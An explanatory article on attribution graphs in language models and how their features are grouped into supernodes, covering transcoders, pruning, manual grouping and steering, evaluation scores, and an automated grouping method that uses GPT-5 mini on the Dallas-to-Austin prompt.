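# Automated grouping of attribution-graph features into supernodes

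## Attribution graphs and why their features are grouped

An attribution graph shows how a language model arrived at one output on one prompt. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt (words or word fragments), the internal units that were active while the model processed them, and the candidate next tokens. Each edge's weight measures the direct influence of one node on another. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to describe a neural network's internal computation in terms a person can follow. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025).

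Even a short prompt produces a graph with hundreds or thousands of nodes, many of which represent nearly the same thing. Analysts make the graph readable by merging related nodes into named groups called supernodes. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) estimate in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that this takes one to two researcher-hours for a full graph, and several groups have tried to automate it.

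The prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which should be completed with "Austin", recurs throughout this literature. A language model might reach the answer as a person would, going from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital. Or it might have seen enough sentences about Dallas and Austin to link the two directly. The output is the same either way, so telling the two apart requires looking at the model's internals. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines the question in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic production model, using a version of the prompt that opens with "Fact:". Patel and colleagues use Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. So does *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026), which reports that Gemma also predicts Austin, with a probability of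 about 0.30.

### Features and transcoders

Both models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, which successive layers read from and add to. Attention layers move information between token positions. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process information within a single position, using many neurons. Neurons would be the natural nodes for a graph, but they are typically polysemantic, meaning that each one responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

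Researchers get around this by training a second network that has far more units than its input vector has dimensions, under a constraint that lets only a few units be active at a time. These units are called features, and many correspond to something nameable, such as mentions of Texas. To interpret a feature, an analyst or a language model reads the texts that activate it most strongly and looks at which output tokens it makes more or less likely. Some researchers skip the second network and build graphs directly from MLP neurons, and "feature" then covers those neurons too.

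The best-known network of this kind, the sparse autoencoder, reconstructs the activations it receives. Its features therefore describe the model's state at only one point, which is not enough for a circuit. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda) explains that such a feature is usually a combination of extremely many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so tracing a circuit through all of them gives an intractably large result. A transcoder avoids this problem by predicting an MLP layer's output from its input, so its features can stand in for the neurons.

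A single-layer transcoder replaces one MLP layer. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. In Ameisen and colleagues' notation, the reconstructed output of the MLP in layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the features that read at layer $\ell'$ and each $W_{dec}$ is a matrix of learned weights. Training balances reconstruction error against a penalty on active features. The public CLT for Gemma-2-2B has about 2.5 million features over 26 layers. Anthropic's largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

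### Frozen attention and linear edges

Replacing every MLP layer in a model with its transcoder reconstruction produces a replacement model, which copies the original imperfectly. For an 18-layer test model, the replacement model built from the largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) that Ameisen and colleagues trained matched the original's top next token on 50% of their test prompts. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded trivial cases.

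For any one prompt they therefore build a local replacement model. It keeps the transcoder features but reuses the attention patterns, which set how much each token position reads from the others, and the denominators that normalisation steps use to rescale vectors, both taken from the original model's run on that prompt. It also adds an error term at every layer and position, equal to the difference between the original output and the transcoder's. The model's final outputs on this prompt then match the original's exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

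Freezing the attention patterns is what makes the edges computable. Normally both the patterns and the denominators depend on the activations, so changing one feature would change them as well, and its effect on another feature would have no fixed rate. With both held constant, everything between one feature's output and another feature's input is addition and multiplication by fixed numbers. Double the activation of a Dallas feature and its contribution to a Texas feature doubles. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

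$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ sums over every path from $s$ to $t$ that runs through the residual stream and attention without passing through another feature. The edges into a feature add up to its input, before the threshold that determines whether it fires. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for building these graphs, note that a single backward pass from the target gives the exact direct effect of every earlier node on it. The error terms go into the graph too, as error nodes, which feed other nodes but have no inputs and no interpretation.

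Because attention patterns are frozen, an attribution graph doesn't explain why the model attended to a particular word. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that the prediction "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why attention went back to that word, which is the interesting part. Later work on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes this research, adds attributions for attention itself. Grouping nodes cannot restore a step that is missing from the graph, which is one reason for modest expectations. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

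### Node influence and pruning

Something like a hundred features are active at each token position, and the edges between them can run to millions even for a short prompt. Most have little to do with the output. To rank the nodes, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge weight and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix $A$. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and the influence of one node on another is the total strength of all paths between them:

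$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

A node's influence score is the average of its total influence on each output token, weighted by the token's probability. Total influence includes indirect paths as well as direct edges. Suppose that 60% of the input to the output token "Austin" comes from a feature that promotes Austin and 40% comes directly from a Texas feature, which also supplies half the input to the Austin-promoting feature. The Texas feature then has an influence of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, while the Austin-promoting feature has 0.6. The score ignores signs, so a node that pushes strongly against the eventual answer can rank as high as one that pushes for it.

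Over 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in turn (set its activation to zero) and measured how much the output changed. Node influence predicted the change better than direct edge weights did, and both predicted it better than raw activation did.

Pruning ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the highest-ranked ones until together they account for a chosen share (the threshold) of the total influence. At the default threshold of 0.8, the number of nodes falls about tenfold, while the share of the behaviour that the graph explains drops by about 20%. A similar step then prunes the edges, keeping roughly one in 500.

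The number of nodes that remain depends heavily on the setup. Birardi and Paulo say that a graph for a short factual prompt on Gemma-2-2B routinely contains 600 to 5,000 CLT features. Patel and colleagues use single-layer transcoders on the same model and prune much harder.

| Setup | Prompt | Influence threshold | Size of graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model, CLT (Ameisen and colleagues) | an acronym | 0.95 | 236 |
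| same | same | 0.8 | 55 |
| same | same | 0.7 | 27 |
| Gemma-2-2B, CLT (Birardi and Paulo) | Dallas | their own cumulative threshold | 1,182 |
| Gemma-2-2B, single-layer transcoders (Patel and colleagues) | Dallas | 0.4 | 42 |
| same | 100 questions about capitals | 0.4 | about 40–80 |
| same | 15 varied reference prompts | 0.7 | about 585 |

A threshold of 0.7 leaves 27 nodes in one setup and about 585 in another, so the threshold is hard to interpret without knowing the model and transcoder. Sorting 42 features into supernodes is easier than sorting 1,182, but pruning to the smaller set discards a good deal of the computation. In the acronym graph, the surviving features' share of influence fell from 0.87 at the loosest threshold to 0.58 at the tightest.

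### Why one concept fills many nodes

Pruning removes nodes that matter little, but many of the remaining nodes duplicate each other. One cause is feature splitting, in which transcoders learn several narrow features where a person would expect a single broad one. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. Larger transcoders seemed to have narrower features. These narrow features may well be meaningful, since different contexts call for "during" in different ways, but they make finer distinctions than the analysis needs. For example, in a prompt that the model completes with the acronym DAG, three features fire on the word "Digital", each sensitive to different capitalisation or context, but all that matters for the completion is that the word begins with D.

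Similar features also repeat across layers. In many models the residual stream grows in magnitude from layer to layer, so information written early fades in relative terms unless later layers write it again. Single-layer transcoders represent each rewrite as a separate feature. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) had already described such "pass-through" features in sparse autoencoders, where features in adjacent layers have similar meanings and are highly correlated. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. Their cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reduced this path to features in layer 1, because one CLT feature can write to all later layers.

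In the single-layer version, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other. The tidier cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graph shows none of this. If the original model really works that way, the CLT graph has merged away part of the mechanism before any analyst works on it.

Graphs also gain nodes because each node is a feature at a particular token position, so a feature that fires on four tokens of the prompt appears four times. Some features contribute only part of an effect, with several pushing the same way and none producing it alone. In the graph for DAG, the group that promotes an initial D has six features and the group that promotes A in second place has one. Reversing the sign of that single feature's activation barely changed the output, and Ameisen and colleagues needed an intervention five times as strong to see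 an effect. They list several hypotheses for this redundancy without settling on one.

### Supernodes and say-X features

A supernode is a named group of nodes that an analyst treats as a single node. Ameisen and colleagues group features that fire in similar contexts, have similar effects on the output, or have similar edges, depending on which similarity matters for the claim they want to make. They generally want members to promote one another and to push downstream nodes in the same direction. Membership therefore depends on the prompt. For example, the three "Digital" features belong together when the task is to produce an acronym, but might not in a text about digital signal processing.

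Names need to distinguish features that represent X in the text already read from say-X features, which promote X as a coming output token and often fire on the small words just before X appears. Patel and colleagues describe both kinds in the Dallas graph. One feature fires on mentions of Texas and its cities and counties. Another, labeled "say capital city", fires on words like "in", "from" and "the" ahead of a place name and promotes Washington, Beijing and Canberra. Other features are harder to classify. One fires on the word "capital" in the sense of loans and capital markets, and another fires on the names of states and promotes "governor". A supernode called "capital" could plausibly include the finance feature, the say-capital-city feature, both or neither, and each choice gives a different account of how the model reached Austin.

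Using grouped features, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku answers the Dallas question through a chain from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" together to Austin, alongside a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. They fixed their groups first and then intervened on the original model. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged, and led the model to name other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, the model answered Sacramento, which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce by itself.

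All of this relied on manual grouping. Ameisen and colleagues had tried clustering features by their decoder vectors and by the graph's edges, but found no automated method that could produce the range of groupings they needed. Three newer approaches group features by their written descriptions, by their responses to variations on the prompt, or by what activates them and how they affect the output. All three raise the questions of whether their groups match those an analyst would build, and how much a match would matter, since Ameisen and colleagues call their own grouping somewhat subjective.

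Merging features can also hide differences in what they do. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) include a preliminary example. When the model has to name the colour of grass in one word, two features fire on the same token in similar middle layers. Their top texts are similar, and their output tokens all relate to green. Grouping by these descriptors would put both features in one supernode, but inhibiting one changes the answer to red, while inhibiting the other has no effect.

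## How analysts build supernodes by hand

Analysts follow no fixed protocol when they group features. A LessWrong post titled *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes the usual workflow as inspecting a feature's activations across many examples, grouping features that seem to play similar roles, and refining the groups by trial and error. Analysts do most of this in an interactive viewer that Ameisen and colleagues built and circuit-tracer reuses. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features of open models, lets people use circuit-tracer in the browser without writing code.

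### Reading features and tracing back from the output

The viewer plots the pruned graph. Clicking on a node shows the nodes that contribute most to it and the nodes it contributes most to. For a feature, the viewer also shows the texts that activate it most and its top output tokens. Ameisen and colleagues also include texts that activate the feature more weakly, which is useful because weak activations are often polysemantic.

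Patel and colleagues point out that human analysts often search backward from the output. On the Dallas prompt, an analyst would start at the output node "Austin" and look at its strongest inputs. Some are likely to be late-layer features that promote particular tokens. If one of them fires on the final "is" and raises "Austin", it is a candidate for a say-Austin group. The analyst then clicks on the feature to see its inputs, and repeats this step until reaching early features that respond to the word "Dallas".

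Features at the two ends of this trail are the easiest to label because they respond to or promote specific words. Those in the middle layers are more abstract, and Ameisen and colleagues also look at the features they connect to before labeling them. A 2025 survey of circuit research by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describes the result of such a search in Gemma-2-2B on a reworded prompt, "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Texas features activate first, followed by say-Austin features, and there are also shortcut paths directly from Dallas to Austin. An analyst who followed only the strongest edge at each step could miss one of these routes.

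Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatically generated labels but generally found human labels more reliable. But when they checked their own labels on addition problems, where they could list every possible input, they found numerous mistakes in the labels they had written from example texts alone. They also say their interpretations are typically much too coarse to account for a feature's precise activations.

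### Deciding which features belong together

Ameisen and colleagues group features that share a facet relevant to the prompt, even if those features also have other meanings. In their graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the Michael Jordan supernode contains features sensitive to "Michael", a layer-1 feature that responds to the full name, features for other celebrities, and polysemantic features that fire on Michael Jordan and on unrelated concepts. One member fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on Michael Jordan.

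This rule helps decide whether to group the finance sense of "capital" in the Dallas graph with the other "capital" features. The feature's description is about loans and capital markets, so someone reading only descriptions would probably leave it out. An analyst would also check its edges. If it raises the same downstream nodes as the other "capital" features, it can join them, because the word matters here, not the topic. If its edges to those nodes are negative or negligible, it stays out.

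A supernode's name describes the analyst's claim about the prompt and may fit some members badly. Ameisen and colleagues describe manual grouping as labour-intensive and likely to lose information. They also say it makes mechanisms hard to compare across prompts, because another prompt may activate a different subset of the relevant features. "Texas" groups from two graphs can therefore have only some members in common, even when the model is doing the same thing in both.

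### Pinning, naming and computing edges

When analysts find a feature worth keeping, they pin it, which copies it into a separate pane for the subgraph. In circuit-tracer, they do this by control-clicking the feature, according to the instructions from Hanna and colleagues. They merge pinned nodes into a supernode by holding the G key while clicking on them, and rename the supernode by clicking on the label underneath. The program stores all of this in the page's web address, so analysts can share a subgraph as a link, and a script can extract the supernodes from the link to steer them.

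Merging nodes means that the edges between them need merging as well. Adding up all the edges would overstate the connection into a group whose members mostly activate one another. For the edge from a source supernode $P$ to a target supernode $Q$, Ameisen and colleagues use a weighted average over the target's members:

$$E_{P \to Q} = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{j \in Q} f_j \sum_{i \in P} A_{ji}, \qquad F = \sum_{j \in Q} f_j$$

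Here $A_{ji}$ is the normalised weight of the edge from node $i$ to node $j$, and $f_j$ is the fraction of node $j$'s input that comes from outside its own supernode.

Suppose a Texas supernode has two features. The first receives half its input from the Dallas supernode and half from the second Texas feature, so $f$, the fraction of its input from outside the group, is 0.5. The second receives 80% of its input from Dallas and 20% from other groups, so its $f$ is 1. The edge from Dallas to Texas is then (0.5 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.8) / 1.5 = 0.70, whereas a plain average would give 0.65. The formula gives the first feature less weight because it partly relays input that the second has already received.

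The formula for an edge's weight averages over target members but sums over source members, so adding features to a source group tends to make its outgoing edges heavier. If an analyst builds one large group and several small ones, the large group's outgoing edges will look thicker partly because of its size.

### Testing a group by steering

A supernode graph is a hypothesis about the model, and analysts test it by changing the activations of a whole group and observing the output. Neuronpedia added steering of supernodes to its interface in August 2025. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, demonstrated it on the Dallas graph with three experiments:

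| Change | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress the "capital" supernode | Texas |
| Suppress the "Texas" supernode | Albany |
| Add a California feature | Sacramento |

These results fit a chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Without the "capital" group, the model names the state instead of its capital, and without the "Texas" group, it names the wrong state capital. Lin calls this "pretty strong evidence" but notes that it does not prove the hypothesis. The demonstration covers a single prompt and omits the obvious control of steering an arbitrary group of the same size.

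How to carry out the change is less obvious than it sounds. Because a cross-layer transcoder feature writes to many layers, the effect it has at one layer may already contribute to what the original model computes at the next. Simply adding the feature's output vector at every layer would then count the same effect more than once. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They run the model normally and record each MLP layer's output, $y^{\ell}$. For a chosen range of layers, they then compute modified outputs in which the activations of the steered features $S$ are multiplied by a factor $M$:

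$$\tilde{y}^{\ell} = y^{\ell} + (M-1)\sum_{i \in S} a_i\, W_{dec,i}^{\ell}$$

Setting $M$ to 0 ablates the features and setting it to −1 reverses them. The researchers hold the MLP outputs in the range at these modified values and run the rest of the model from the last layer of the range. Later layers can respond to the change, but layers inside the range cannot. Attention patterns stay as they were in the normal run.

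The choice of layer range affects the result. In the acronym graph, the "Analytics" features act mostly through groups such as "say DAG" in layer 13 and beyond. A range that covers those groups also stops them from reacting, so Ameisen and colleagues expected the effect of suppressing "Analytics" to level off before layer 13 and then shrink as the range extended further. For their main experiments, they picked the range that suppressed the output most for each supernode, which is a reasonable way to find an effect but favours the hypothesis.

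The alternative, iterative patching, recomputes the features inside the range so they respond to the change. It captures more of a feature's total effect, but it can produce cascading errors because the transcoder repeatedly encodes and decodes its own imperfect output. Hanna and colleagues' circuit-tracer uses iterative patching by default and offers constrained patching as an option. Two analysts who steer the same supernode may therefore be running different experiments, so a report of the result needs to name the method.

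Steering also provides little evidence about the direct effect of one feature on another. With attention frozen, that effect is close to guaranteed, because the experiment uses the same fixed weights from which the graph's edges were calculated. An analyst therefore learns little if suppressing the Dallas group weakens the Texas group. The analyst learns more by checking what happens further along, such as whether the probability of "Austin" falls and whether the "capital" group stays as active as before. Ameisen and colleagues reverse each supernode in turn and record the total activation of all the others, which gives a pattern of changes to compare with the graph.

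Analysts also choose how strongly to change the features. Ameisen and colleagues describe their choice as somewhat ad hoc. They often had to push features to negative multiples of their original activation to change the output, probably because the features capture only part of the mechanism. An analyst who keeps increasing the strength until the answer changes will rarely see a hypothesis fail, so it matters whether the answer changes to the predicted one.

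Broader checks support the graph over short distances. Ameisen and colleagues ablated individual features on 20 prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence the graph assigned to a pair of features and the measured effect. They also perturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way. One layer later, the two had changed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences compounded over subsequent layers, so a long chain of supernodes is less reliable than any single link in it.

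### Completeness and replacement scores

A supernode graph also leaves things out, and two scores measure how much. Consider first a whole graph, where the unexplained part consists of error nodes. Every path traced backward from the output ends either at a prompt token or at an error node, because these are the only nodes without inputs. The replacement score is the share of influence that ends at prompt tokens:

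$$R = \frac{\sum_{\text{tokens}} I(n)}{\sum_{\text{tokens}} I(n) + \sum_{\text{errors}} I(n)}$$

where $I(n)$ is a node's influence on the output. Completeness is more lenient. It takes each feature or output node, finds the fraction of its direct input that does not come from error nodes, and averages these fractions with the nodes' influence as weights:

$$C = \frac{\sum_t I(t)\,\left(1 - \sum_{\text{errors } e} A_{t,e}\right)}{\sum_t I(t)}$$

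Here $A$ is the matrix of normalised edges, and an output node's weight is its probability.

Suppose the output gets all its input from feature F. F gets 80% of its input from feature G and 20% from an error node, and G gets half from a prompt token and half from an error node. The share of influence that can be traced to the prompt is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the replacement score is 0.4. Completeness is (1 + 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 + 1 + 0.8), or about 0.79, because most of the input across the three nodes comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes. A path counts towards replacement only if it avoids error nodes all the way back to the prompt, so long chains lower the replacement score more than completeness.

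Ameisen and colleagues report nearly equal completeness for a cross-layer transcoder (0.80) and single-layer transcoders (0.78) on the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". The replacement scores differ more, at 0.61 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for the single-layer ones. Single-layer graphs have longer paths (an average of 3.7 steps against 2.3 on an analogy prompt about capitals), which probably explains much of the difference in replacement scores.

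For a subgraph that an analyst has pinned, the calculation is the same except that every ungrouped feature joins the leftover. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues treat pruned nodes this way, adding each one's contribution to the error node at the same layer and token position. They do this before taking absolute values, so contributions with opposite signs can partly cancel. Under Birardi and Paulo's definitions, the completeness score of a pinned subgraph is the influence-weighted share of the members' inputs that comes from grouped features. The replacement score is the share of influence from prompt to output that flows through grouped features.

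Both scores depend on which features the analyst pinned, not on how well they are grouped, so merging all of them into one meaningless supernode would leave the scores unchanged. A low score is not necessarily a failing. Ameisen and colleagues do not calculate sufficiency for the simplified diagrams in their paper, because these often omit parts of the computation that are necessary but uninteresting, such as features that detect that a prompt is a maths problem.

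### The hand-built reference sets

Later attempts at automation need human groupings to compare themselves with, and three sets serve this purpose.

The smallest example is the public Dallas graph on Neuronpedia, in which a human annotator pinned 21 features and sorted them into five named supernodes. Birardi and Paulo give its completeness as 0.70 and its replacement score as 0.30. Most of the direct input to the important nodes is accounted for, but 70% of the influence on the answer passes through an error node or a feature that the annotator left out. Birardi and Paulo have graphs for all 50 US states, but only this one has human labels, so their comparison with human work relies on a single prompt.

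Patel and colleagues use a broader set of 15 annotated graphs from circuit-tracer, covering a variety of Gemma-2-2B prompts. On average, the annotators grouped 33.7 features per graph into 6.6 supernodes. That is roughly 6% of the 585 or so features left at the 0.7 threshold, all of which an automated method has to handle if it tries to annotate everything. Annotators may have left a feature ungrouped because it was irrelevant or because they never examined it, so these annotations can't be used to tell whether a method that groups 200 features per graph is adding useful detail or clutter.

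The third set comes from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which divides the MLP neurons in the Texas circuit into eight groups. Because the groups contain neurons rather than transcoder features, only methods that can work on neurons can be scored against these groups.

### Time and agreement between analysts

Patel and colleagues give an estimate of one to two researcher-hours per graph, which they credit to the *Biology* paper by Lindsey and colleagues. Birardi and Paulo put the figure at about two hours for an experienced analyst, citing another 2025 work led by Lindsey. The LessWrong post attributes the same two hours to a Neuronpedia podcast. These all look like practitioners' estimates, not measured times, and it is unclear whether they include steering.

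Even these rough estimates explain the interest in automation. If they hold for the 15 circuit-tracer graphs, annotators spent two to four minutes per grouped feature, including time spent on features they rejected. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues reported in 2025 that Neuronpedia's users had generated over 7,000 graphs. Annotating them all by hand, at one to two hours each, would take 7,000 to 14,000 hours.

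Nobody appears to have measured how closely two analysts agree when they group the same graph independently. Ameisen and colleagues do not quantify the coherence of their supernodes and leave readers to judge whether the groupings are sensible. Patel and colleagues, and Birardi and Paulo, each compare their output with one human version of a graph, and neither paper reports a second version in its main results. Without a measure of agreement between analysts, it is hard to tell whether an automatic grouping that differs from the reference is wrong or differs only as another analyst's might.

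The reference sets may also understate how much analysts differ. Anthropic says that Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed circuit-tracer as Anthropic Fellows, mentored by Ameisen and Lindsey, so its annotated graphs probably follow the habits of one research group. Analysts from elsewhere could disagree about which features to choose as well as how to divide them. Only about 34 of 585 features were grouped, which leaves a lot of room for disagreement about the choice, and a study that gave both analysts the same pinned features would miss that disagreement.

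## Grouping by a language model that reads feature descriptions

Analysts spend much of their time reading the texts that activate each feature and labeling it. Patel and colleagues instead use GPT-5 mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, to write a short description of every feature in a pruned graph and then sort the list of descriptions into named supernodes. The method needs no training and computes no similarity scores, so every choice depends on prompts written in ordinary English.

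Annotating a graph costs about $0.05 in model fees for 40 to 80 features and about $0.60 for about 585 features, or roughly a tenth of a cent per feature. At these prices, annotating Neuronpedia's 7,000 user-made graphs would cost between $350 and $4,200.

### Describing each feature

For each feature, GPT-5 mini receives the graph's prompt, five texts that strongly activate the feature (with the triggering words marked), and the output tokens that the feature most promotes and suppresses. It returns a label of one to five words and a fragment or two of detail. For example, it labels the Texas feature in the Dallas graph "Texas (state)" and adds that the feature tends to promote "Texas", "TX" and "Texan".

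Patel and colleagues tell the model to treat the activating texts as its main evidence. Output tokens can be noisy, so the model should use them only when they form a clear and consistent pattern. It may use the graph's prompt to settle an ambiguity but not as proof. Without that restriction, a prompt that mentions "the state containing Dallas" could lead the model to label features as being about Texas when they have little to do with it.

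The output tokens matter because activating texts alone give a poor account of what a feature does. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested this on four models, including Gemma-2-2B, in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. They amplified a feature, let the model write some text, and asked a judge model to use the feature's description to pick out that text from three sets. For sparse autoencoder features in Gemma's residual stream, the judge chose correctly 49% of the time with descriptions based on activating texts and 56.5% of the time with descriptions based on promoted and suppressed tokens, where chance was one in three. Descriptions based on activating texts were better at predicting what triggers a feature, and combining the two worked best on both tests. One feature in the paper fires on sentences about business competition and promotes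 words about war. A reader needs both facts to see that the feature helps produce phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

GPT-5 mini also decides at this stage whether a feature gets a "say" label. If the marked words are content words, the label should name the concept. If they are small structural words consistently followed by the same kind of thing, the label should be "say" followed by that thing. When the evidence is unclear, the model should leave "say" out.

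This test leaves room for judgment. GPT-5 mini labelled the Dallas feature that fires on state names "say governor", giving the output tokens more weight than the marked words, even though the marked words are content words. That is probably the better label, but another run might have chosen "US states", which would have put the feature in a different group.

Patel and colleagues checked the descriptions by giving a language model the evidence for one feature and ten candidate descriptions. It picked the right description 79.9% of the time, against 10% by chance. Given one description and ten text excerpts, half of them from the described feature, it identified the right excerpts with 85.4% accuracy, against 50% by chance. Some errors may be harmless, because several features can represent nearly the same thing and so would have nearly the same description.

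Both checks measure whether a description fits the feature's texts and tokens, not whether the feature has the effect described. Friedman and Song (2026) criticise the method for this in *Circuit-Diff*, arguing that it inherits the faithfulness problems of machine-written descriptions, which can fail when researchers intervene on the model. They instead edit a single fact in the model, such as moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and look for the features whose role in the graph changes. Patel and colleagues' grouping step uses only the descriptions, so it cannot correct a wrong one.

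### Three phases of grouping

In the discovery phase, GPT-5 mini receives the 50 features with the most influence on the output and proposes a set of named groups. In the assignment phase, it places the remaining features, 50 at a time, either in an existing group or in "Ungrouped". It can create a new group in this phase only if the concept is missing from the list, clearly relevant, and specific enough that several features would share it. In the refinement phase, it reviews the whole result.

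Because grouping starts with the most influential features, the groups reflect the parts of the graph that matter most to the output. But a concept represented by many weak features may never get a group, since the assignment phase discourages new groups.

A graph of 585 features needs 11 batches in the assignment phase. The graphs for questions about capitals average only about 45 features, so for most of them the discovery phase processes all the features and the assignment phase has little or nothing to do. Good results on those graphs therefore provide little evidence about how well assignment works on larger ones.

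Discovery deliberately favors splitting groups, while refinement favors consolidating them. During discovery, GPT-5 mini should create two narrow groups rather than one vague one, because refinement can merge groups but cannot easily recover a lost distinction. During refinement, the model can dissolve groups that name a grammatical pattern, merge groups for irrelevant senses of a word, rename unclear groups, move misplaced features, and drop groups with no connection to the prompt or the answer, but it should make only changes it is confident about.

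On the 15 reference graphs from circuit-tracer, refinement reduced the average number of groups from 11.1 to 8.3 and the number of grouped features from about 250 to about 208. After refinement, nearly two-thirds of the features in those graphs are ungrouped. The groups score well against human annotations on automated tests of coherence, though these tests have limits.

### What the rules keep apart

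The most important rule is to keep "say X" features separate from features that represent X. In the Dallas graph, a feature that represents Texas helps the model reach "Austin", while a feature that promotes "Texas" as the next word pushes it towards a wrong answer. A single "Texas" supernode containing both would appear to support the answer and compete with it. Patel and colleagues treat the separation as a hard constraint, and one misplaced feature is enough reason to split a group.

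Groups named "suppress X" stay apart from both because suppressing a word and promoting it are opposite causal roles. The separation is especially important because the influence score ignores signs, so a mixed group would rank highly even if its members largely cancelled each other out. However, the describing prompt doesn't mention suppressors. It lists only features that respond to particular tokens, features that promote them, and more abstract features in between. A "suppress X" group can therefore form only if GPT-5 mini happens to mention suppression in its descriptions.

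Group names must keep named entities specific. If several descriptions mention California, the group should be called "say California" rather than "say a place", because the broader name wouldn't explain why the model answered Austin and not Albany. Names must also come from the members' descriptions, not from the prompt or the predicted output, which makes it harder for GPT-5 mini to read the expected answer into the graph.

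Features for prepositions, punctuation and words like "is" go to Ungrouped because they are active in almost any sentence and so rarely help to explain a particular answer. However, three of the 15 reference prompts depend on agreement between subject and verb. For example, the model should continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are", and an analyst would want a group for the plural subject. Patel and colleagues' general instructions make an exception when the prompt or output is about grammar, but the discovery prompt forbids grammatical groups "under any circumstances". GPT-5 mini therefore gets conflicting instructions for these three prompts.

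For everything else, GPT-5 mini uses the prompt to judge how fine the groups should be. A distinction is worth keeping only if it is relevant to the question or the model's answer. Human analysts apply the same criterion when they merge three "Digital" features in an acronym graph. However, a feature's description may not reveal which distinctions are relevant. On addition prompts, the method mostly names digits and plus signs instead of steps in the calculation.

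The table applies these rules to five features from the Dallas graph.

| Description | Fires on | Promotes | Where the rules place it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas (city) | Dallas and local names | nothing specific | a "Dallas" group |
| Texas (state) | Texas, its cities and counties | "Texas", "TX", "Texan" | a "Texas" group |
| say capital city | "in", "from", "the" before a place | Washington, Beijing, Canberra | a "say capital city" group |
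| capital (economics) | "capital" in texts about finance | nothing specific | "capital (general)" |
| say "governor" | names of states | "governor" | unclear |

The Texas feature counts as the concept rather than a say-Texas feature because the marked words in its texts are mostly "Texas", although it also promotes that word. The grammar rule doesn't exclude the say-capital-city feature, even though it fires on structural words, because the feature sets up a meaningful category of word.

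The finance sense of "capital" can have its own group during discovery. During refinement, GPT-5 mini merges any groups for senses the prompt doesn't need into a fallback group named after the word, here "capital (general)", and leaves the group for the right sense unchanged. The instructions rule out a name like "economic capital" because economics is irrelevant to the question. The drawback is that readers of the finished graph wouldn't guess from the new name that the group is about loans and capital markets.

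The automatic method separates the finance feature from the other "capital" features by dictionary sense, even when their edges, which a human analyst would check, lead to the same nodes. It can therefore split one mechanism in the model into two groups.

The governor feature has no obvious place. It relates to states, but "governor" is neither in the prompt nor on the path to Austin. GPT-5 mini has instructions both to prefer a plausible existing group over Ungrouped for borderline features and not to force a match. A "say governor" group could also survive refinement, which is lenient towards neighbouring topics. Different runs could reasonably group the feature differently.

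### Finding the intermediate step

To test the method on more than one graph, Patel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts like the one about Dallas. Half ask for the capital of a US state containing some city or landmark, and half ask for the capital of a country. For "The capital of the country containing Toronto is", a person would go from Toronto to Canada and then to Ottawa. Patel and colleagues checked whether each annotated graph contained a supernode for the intermediate state or country, such as Canada, which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. GPT-5 mini produced one in 97 of the 100 graphs.

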